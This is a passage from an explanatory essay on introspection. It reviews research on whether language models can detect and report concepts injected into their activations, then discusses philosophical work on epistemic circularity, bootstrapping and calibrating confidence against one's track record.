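Their other results fit this. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often after injections in the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, perhaps because the injection took time to override "apple".

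Their controls also revealed more yes-saying than Lindsey had found. In many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even in a layer where the two rates differed, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often about its own injected thoughts, so some of its detection was real. But a researcher who had tested the wrong layer could easily have mistaken a bias for self-knowledge.

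Singh and colleagues doubt that the models even recognize an injection as an injection. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B all roughly reproduced Lindsey's results. But when the researchers injected nothing and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept, Llama and Qwen still often reported an injected thought. When asked to choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change, Llama performed near chance, Qwen mostly chose "no change", and Gemma also failed.

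Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything irregular. This seems right, but it doesn't prove that they know nothing about themselves. A prompt about an obsession changes a model's activations too, so the model may be right that its state is unusual and wrong only about the cause. A man can know that he is dizzy without knowing whether he has a fever or has drunk too much. Singh and colleagues allow that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, and deny only that the experiments show this.

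### How models detect an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Components they call gates normally push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many components in earlier layers, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance. Together these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes".

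They tested this by changing the gates directly. When they injected concepts but held the gates at their normal values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they injected no concept but set the gates to the values an injection would have produced, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25 per cent of trials. Naming the concept depended on largely separate components in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's view.

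These results make it unlikely that the explanation is a general tendency to say yes. They do less to answer Singh and colleagues. A default "no" that is overridden when enough components register a disturbance is more complex than the simple threshold rule they had imagined, but similar to it. Nothing in it obviously represents the disturbance as the model's own thought.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found that models that had learnt to report low-level signals arising in their own processing relied on the components that detect anomalies. These components can therefore also contribute to reports about states that nobody injected, at least after suitable training.

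Macar and colleagues also found when the ability appears during training. After pretraining alone, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. They also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose makers have published a copy from each stage of training. Training it on examples of good answers did not help. Hits first exceeded false alarms, by about 10 percentage points, after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The subject of those answers made little difference.

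Later training can also hide the ability, because it often teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate at one strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They then trained a single fixed pattern to add to the model's activations. Adding it raised detection of concepts not used in that training by 75 percentage points, without any false alarms.

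Fine-tuning can improve detection further. According to Macar and colleagues, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa (2026) trained models that detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of concepts that had not appeared in the training, again without false alarms. Singh and colleagues set such results aside because the training may create a new mechanism instead of revealing an existing one. That distinction matters for whether ordinary models introspect, but a trained model's reports can be reliable wherever the ability came from, as long as they remain accurate outside the conditions of the training.

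### Information that a model has but does not report

A model with a low detection rate may lack information about a change, or may have the information but not use it in its answer. According to Macar and colleagues, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found unused information of this kind in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model almost never reported an injection made earlier in the conversation, but its middle layers showed signs of detection. The detection rate in its reports rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included an accurate account of how such introspection might work. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, likewise found that probes could recover information about an alteration when the model's reports were unreliable.

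Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared the information in OLMo 3 32B's activations with what the model reported at different stages of pretraining. They altered the model's activations for one of nine numbered sentences as it read them, then asked it which one. This question avoids the bias towards answering yes, and a random guess is right 11.1 per cent of the time. They also trained a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

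The model contained the information long before it could report it. After the model had read 8.4 billion tokens, early in its training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent. By the end of pretraining, the probe had reached 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent.

Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, because the way such networks pass information along leaves traces of an alteration in later activations. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that a model can locate a strong disturbance without having any general ability to inspect its own processing. Their alteration was four times as large as the typical activation, and the model's score fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when they made it in a slightly later layer.

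Even so, the model learned, without preference training, to report something true about its own processing that was not in the text. This need not contradict Macar and colleagues, whose task was to decide whether anything had happened at all. Saying yes too readily would hurt a model's performance on that task, but not on this one, which was to choose one of nine sentences.

### Which reports deserve trust

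Language models' reports about their learnt preferences are the best supported, because they match the models' choices and partly depend on the same computation as those choices. But the evidence comes from artificial preferences in a few models, and smaller models that chose equally well gave useless reports. Models also have some advantage in predicting their own behaviour, though this advantage could come from simulating the behaviour.

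The results on injected thoughts support the narrower claim that, after preference training, some models can detect that their processing has been disturbed. They miss many disturbances, often cannot identify the ones they detect, and may confuse them with an odd prompt. When such a model reports nothing unusual, this is weak evidence that nothing unusual has happened, partly because its training may have taught it to give that report.

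| Kind of report | Models | After what training | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it will say or choose | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and others | Ordinary training, or training in self-prediction | Moderate; none for grammar in smaller models |
| Learnt preferences | Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4 31B | Long training on choices, none on reports | Good within this setting |
| That something has disturbed its activations | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemma 3 27B | Preference training | Few false alarms, many misses |
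| Which concept someone injected | The same models | Ordinary training | Poor, but much better after training on the task |
| Which sentence someone altered | OLMo 3 32B | Pretraining | Good for strong alterations in the first layer |
| Numerical ratings of mood | Eight models, 1 to 27 billion parameters | Ordinary training | Poor |

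## Can an agent confirm its own reliability by itself?

The researchers who tested people and language models could check a self-report against independent evidence. An agent on its own usually has less evidence to check against. Paul, who always says he is not anxious, might try to find out whether he is a good judge of his feelings by counting how many of his past judgements were right. But to decide whether he was right that he was calm on Tuesday, he has little to go on except his impression that he was.

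### Checking a source against itself

Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) examines this difficulty for the senses. The simplest argument for trusting them is their track record, but we have to use our senses to check that record. Suppose someone takes a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking, finds that 97 per cent of them were true, and concludes that sight is reliable. To check one person's belief that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, she had to look for the bird herself or look at a photograph of it. The same problem affects the argument that our senses must be reliable because they help us make successful predictions, since we also use our senses to find out whether the predictions come true.

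Alston calls this argument epistemically circular because anyone who accepts its premises, which are about goldfinches and trees, is already relying on sight. It is not logically circular, because its conclusion, that sight is reliable, is not one of its premises. Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He finds it plausible that introspection is basic, along with perception, memory and reasoning.

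Introspection is a less clear case than sight, because Paul can check his feeling of calm against his heart rate, which he reads with his eyes. But we trust heart rate as a sign of anxiety partly because of what people report feeling, so an argument that Paul's introspection is reliable may still depend on someone's introspection, though not necessarily his own.

Alston thinks an epistemically circular argument can still support its conclusion. Suppose a belief from the senses is justified as long as the person has no reason to distrust it. She can then be justified in believing the premises about goldfinches without first showing that sight is reliable, and those premises can support the conclusion. Alston thinks we have to accept some principle of this kind. If she had to justify her trust in a source before using it, she would first have to justify her trust in whatever she used to do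 so, and so on without end.

The argument cannot persuade anyone who seriously doubts the senses, because they would reject its premises. According to Alston, it can still help someone who has always relied on her senses in practice to see that she has reasons for doing so.

### Fifty calm entries

An example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, and that Titelbaum describes in *Tell Me You Love Me*, suggests that Alston is too generous. Roxanne's fuel gauge works, but she has never checked it against any other measure of the fuel. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. When it reads "half", she reasons in the same way. After many days of this, she infers that the gauge is always right.

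Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is awkward for process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that view, each of Roxanne's daily beliefs seems to be justified, and the conclusion follows from them by ordinary reasoning. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory that lets a source justify beliefs before the agent has any justification for thinking the source reliable.

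Paul can do the same with his feelings. At fifty random moments he writes in a notebook:

1. I seem to feel calm.
2. I feel calm.
3. So this time my introspection was right.

At the end he adds:

4. My introspection was right all fifty times.
5. So my introspection never errs.

Paul is anxious roughly 5 per cent of the time, so two or three of the fifty entries are probably false, yet the notebook shows a perfect score.

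Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 4 only adds up the results. Paul mistakenly treats line 3 as the result of a test. His only ground for line 2 is line 1, so he would have recorded a success whatever he felt. The step from line 4 to line 5 would be reasonable only if the notebook could have shown a failure.

Suppose Paul initially thinks it equally likely that his introspection never errs and that it errs 5 per cent of the time. If he had an independent check that exposed every error, the chance of fifty successes with the 5 per cent error rate would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Fifty successes should then raise his confidence that he never errs from 50 to about 93 per cent. But in the notebook fifty successes are certain whichever is true, so his confidence should stay at 50 per cent. This calculation is Bayesian, meaning that it revises a probability according to how well each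 hypothesis predicted the evidence. Beddor (2026) argues in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that Bayesian tools can solve some of reliabilism's most pressing problems.

Roxanne's reasoning already goes wrong when she counts a single reading as a success, before she generalises from fifty cases. Titelbaum supposes that she knows in advance that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. After one reading, she can deduce from "it was right today" that it is always right, without generalising from anything.

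### What is wrong with the test

Titelbaum argues that bootstrapping is flawed because it allows what he calls a no-lose investigation. In such an investigation, an agent starts with no justification for a claim, knows that it will not end up with justification for the claim's negation, and knows that it will end up with justification for the claim if the claim is true.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests. If the jester has had many, he must tell true stories, and if not, he must invent convincing ones. The king will hear stories of seduction either way. Titelbaum thinks it absurd that the king could learn the answer like this, even if every story were true.

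Vogel had found a difficulty with a similar diagnosis. A person knows that she is conscious, presumably by a reliable process, but she could never discover by that process that she isn't. Titelbaum replies that this is not a no-lose investigation, because she can never investigate whether she is conscious without already having justification for the answer. This reply seems right, but it does not help Paul, who had no good reason to think his introspection infallible when he opened the notebook.

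Jonathan Weisberg (2010) compares bootstrapping to generalising from a small or biased sample, according to his abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'bootstrapping'*. A club secretary who asks the people at a meeting whether they come to meetings will find that they all do, because her method leaves out the absentees. Paul's notebook leaves out his errors in much the same way. Weisberg adds that reliabilists can accept this diagnosis as easily as their opponents can. The diagnosis fits the fifty entries well, but it does not obviously cover Titelbaum's version with a single reading, which involves no sample.

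Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that Weisberg rejects too much, and that modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough. We can certainly learn something about a source from the source itself. A man who weighs the same suitcase twice and gets 18 kilos and then 23 has learnt from his scale that it is bad. His test differs from Paul's because the second reading could disagree with the first. Miguel Ángel Fernández-Vargas (2022) argues that bootstrapping fails because it does not use an independent source. Whichever diagnosis is best, Paul needs a way to find out whether he is calm other than asking himself whether he seems calm.

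### Knowing without a proof

None of this shows that people don't know their own feelings. A small child can know that she is hungry without ever having wondered whether introspection is reliable. According to Bergmann's *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, internalists about justification hold that a belief is justified only if the person is aware of what counts in its favor. Externalists deny this. Reliabilists, who are one kind of externalist, can say that the child's belief is justified because a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone has shown that the process is reliable.

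This is a good answer to someone who says the child knows nothing until she has a proof. *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem* (2012) argues that demanding a proof makes knowledge too intellectual, but also that reliabilists avoid the demand only by treating bootstrapping as harmless.

A reliabilist who wants to credit the child with knowledge and still reject Paul's notebook needs a way to block the reasoning. Titelbaum points out that the reliabilist could deny closure, the principle that an agent with justified premises is also justified in whatever they entail. Another option, which he takes from Crispin Wright, is to say that we are entitled from the start to trust basic faculties such as perception, without evidence. If this holds for introspection too, Paul was already entitled to trust his introspection, so the notebook could not be what entitled him to. It would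 be strange, though, if anyone were entitled from the start to think that his introspection never errs.

Titelbaum's third option is that whenever an agent lacks justification for a claim, it has justification to believe that it lacks it. He proves that this would rule out no-lose investigations, given closure and a principle about expecting future justification. Bounded agents probably do not meet this condition. Justification can fade as gradually as Clara's feeling of cold, so if Williamson is right, an agent near the boundary will sometimes lack justification without being able to tell that it does.

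Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. An agent has animal knowledge when it believes something true because of a reliable ability, whatever it thinks of that ability. Reflective knowledge also requires the agent to understand, reliably, where the belief comes from and why that source deserves trust. A child who can reliably tell when she is hungry has animal knowledge of her hunger. Her mother may have reflective knowledge of her own hunger at noon, because she has learnt that she mistakes tiredness for hunger late at night but not in the middle of the day.

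Paul has opinions about both his feelings and his introspection, but a test he could not fail does not make his opinion about his introspection reflective knowledge. Cohen used Sosa's distinction in his solution to the problem. *Easy knowledge* offers solutions that don't use this distinction, and questions whether Cohen's bootstrapping case is possible as he presents it.

Reflection can support an agent's trust in its own beliefs only up to a point. Alston imagines someone who insists on showing that each of her beliefs is justified, including every belief she uses to show it. To defend her trust in sight, she cites things she has seen. To defend those beliefs, she cites the principle that beliefs from sight are justified. But Alston thinks this principle is true only if sight is reliable, so she must assume what she set out to defend, and this time the argument is logically circular. The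 truthful machine that knows its own code also cannot prove that it is always right, but the reason is a diagonal sentence, not a shortage of independent evidence. The mother can still know more about the sources of her beliefs than her daughter does.

### Tests that an agent can fail

An agent can look for contradictions in its own reports. Suppose a woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions about herself, such as whether she enjoys parties. A month later she answers them again without looking at her first answers, and 30 of her answers change. If the facts have not changed, one answer in each changed pair is wrong, so at least 30 of her 200 answers are wrong and at most 85 per cent are right.

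This refutes the claim that she is right 95 per cent of the time. But the answers in the other 70 pairs might all be correct or all be wrong, so her true rate could be anywhere from 15 to 85 per cent. Consistency alone would not show that she is reliable, since Paul never contradicts himself about being calm. Even to use the contradictions, she has to trust her written answers and her ability to recognise a contradiction, and assume that she understood each question the same way both times.

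Written forecasts can also provide positive evidence. Each Sunday Ruth can write down how likely she is to run on Thursday, and on Thursday she can record whether she ran. Unlike Paul's second line, her Thursday record can contradict her forecast. A logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs in a similar way, since newly proved theorems can contradict its earlier probabilities.

Ruth must still trust her senses and memory when she fills in the record on Thursday, and assume that the coming months will resemble the ones she has scored. She does not have to remember the forecast, because she wrote it down. The method works much better for beliefs about future acts and abilities than for beliefs about present feelings, because nothing that happens on Thursday directly shows whether she felt a faint dread on Sunday.

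An agent may do better to check its feelings by comparing one faculty with another. Paul could compare his impression of being calm with a heart monitor's reading, or with how often he misread a page. Suppose two methods each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, whichever the right answer is, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so they will agree 82 per cent of the time. When they agree, they will be right almost 99 per cent of the time.

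However, two methods that were each *wrong* 90 per cent of the time would also agree in 82 per cent of cases. So agreement supports both methods only if Paul can assume that they are better than chance and do not share their mistakes. If he reads "a little fast" on the monitor as "normal" because he is sure that he is calm, the monitor does not count as a second method.

Paul could also ask his wife. She may have noticed that he paced the kitchen on two of the days when he wrote "calm". Friends can judge us better than we judge ourselves, as Vazire found for intelligence. But to use his wife's answer, Paul has to trust his own hearing, her honesty and her skill at reading him. Some anxiety may never show in his behaviour, and then she will miss it too. If he decides that she must be wrong whenever she disagrees with him, he is relying on the notebook alone again.

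The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that we cannot have noncircular reasons for trusting the sources our beliefs depend on. We can still test any one source against the others. Ruth can check her memory against her diary and her eyesight against an optician's chart, but she has to trust some of her sources while she does so.

### Correcting confidence by its record

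Suppose Ruth has scored 100 forecasts that she held with 90 per cent confidence, and only 70 of them came true. She has now made another forecast with the same confidence. Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, argues that she should correct it in the light of her record and move to 70 per cent. Roush (2017), in *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, writes the rule as a formula:

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

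Here q is the forecast, P is Ruth's confidence, and PR is the objective probability. Under the formula, Ruth's confidence in q should be y on the supposition that her confidence in q is x and the objective probability that q is true, given that she has that confidence, is y. In her case x is 0.9 and y is 0.7.

Roush defends the rule with the Principal Principle, under which an agent should match its confidence to the objective probability when it knows that probability. Someone who knows that a bent coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time should be 70 per cent confident of heads. Ruth's strong feeling that she will run is likewise a sign with a known success rate, and its being her own gives it no extra authority. Roush therefore drops the common requirement that a rational agent respect its own judgement unconditionally. She also drops the requirement that it know its own beliefs perfectly,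 which no bounded agent could meet.

The record has to be long enough to show a real error rate. If Ruth had scored only ten forecasts and seven had come true, the three misses could be bad luck. Assuming that the forecasts are independent, someone whose 90 per cent forecasts were perfectly calibrated would get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7 per cent of the time, but 70 or fewer right out of 100 less than once in a million times.

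Ruth also has to choose the right record. Perhaps 40 of her forecasts were about running and only 16 of those came true, while 60 were about work and 54 of those did. If she moves every forecast to 70 per cent, she will be far too confident about running and not confident enough about work. She should use 40 per cent for running and 90 per cent for work. This is a form of the generality problem that she can partly solve by looking at her notes.

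The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives a harder example. A witness saw the murderer at close range and is sure he is number three in the line-up. She then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident. It isn't obvious whether she should give more weight to what she saw or to the research. Part of the answer is again to find the record of cases closest to hers, such as the one Wixted and Wells reviewed for witnesses who were confident at a fair first line-up.

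Ruth may not know exactly how reliable she is. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to uncertain evidence, including cases of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair judgement. If Ruth thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her success rate is 70 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it is 90 per cent, she can estimate it at 78 per cent, the weighted average (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9).

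### When to stop

The rule seems to start a regress. Once Ruth has lowered her confidence in a forecast from 90 to 70 per cent, she can check how often forecasts she held at 70 per cent came true. If her records show that only 55 per cent did, it looks as though she should move to 55, check her record at that level, and carry on until she has no confidence left in anything.

Roush says that her framework provides a principled way of knowing when to stop, and the formula seems to provide a stopping point. The poor record is for forecasts that Ruth put at 70 per cent from the beginning. Ruth's new forecast is one of those she first put at 90 and then corrected to 70, and 70 per cent of those came true. For this group, x and y are both 0.7, so under the rule her forecast stays the same. The mere possibility that her correction was mistaken doesn't give her a new value for y, so she should change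 the forecast again only if she gets new evidence, such as a year in which only 60 per cent of her corrected forecasts came true.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

Evidence about an agent's reliability is a kind of higher-order evidence, or evidence about whether the agent has judged its other evidence well. The philosopher David Christensen has argued that higher-order evidence can make a person less confident even of a conclusion that her other evidence fully supports.

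Suppose Ruth works out a dose of medicine for her dog from its weight and correctly gets 4 millilitres. She then learns that the pill she took for her headache makes four people in five get such sums wrong without noticing. The dog's weight and the instructions on the bottle still imply 4 millilitres. But on Christensen's view she should lose confidence in her answer, and by Roush's rule her confidence should drop to about 20 per cent if she has no reason to think she is among the unaffected fifth. Her neighbour, who did the same sum but took no pill, has no reason to doubt his own answer when he hears about Ruth's pill.

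Going over the sum in her head would not help Ruth check whether the pill has affected her, because the people it affects also find their sums convincing. Christensen thinks she must set aside her original reasoning, even though this means giving good reasoning less weight than it deserves. González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, agrees that she should be cautious even when the doubt is misleading, but denies that she fails to respond properly to her reasons. On his view, the doubt can temporarily deprive her of those reasons, so she isn't ignoring any reasons she still has.

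They agree that she shouldn't simply trust her answer. She can recover her confidence by doing the sum on a calculator, provided she reads the dog's weight off the vet's card correctly.
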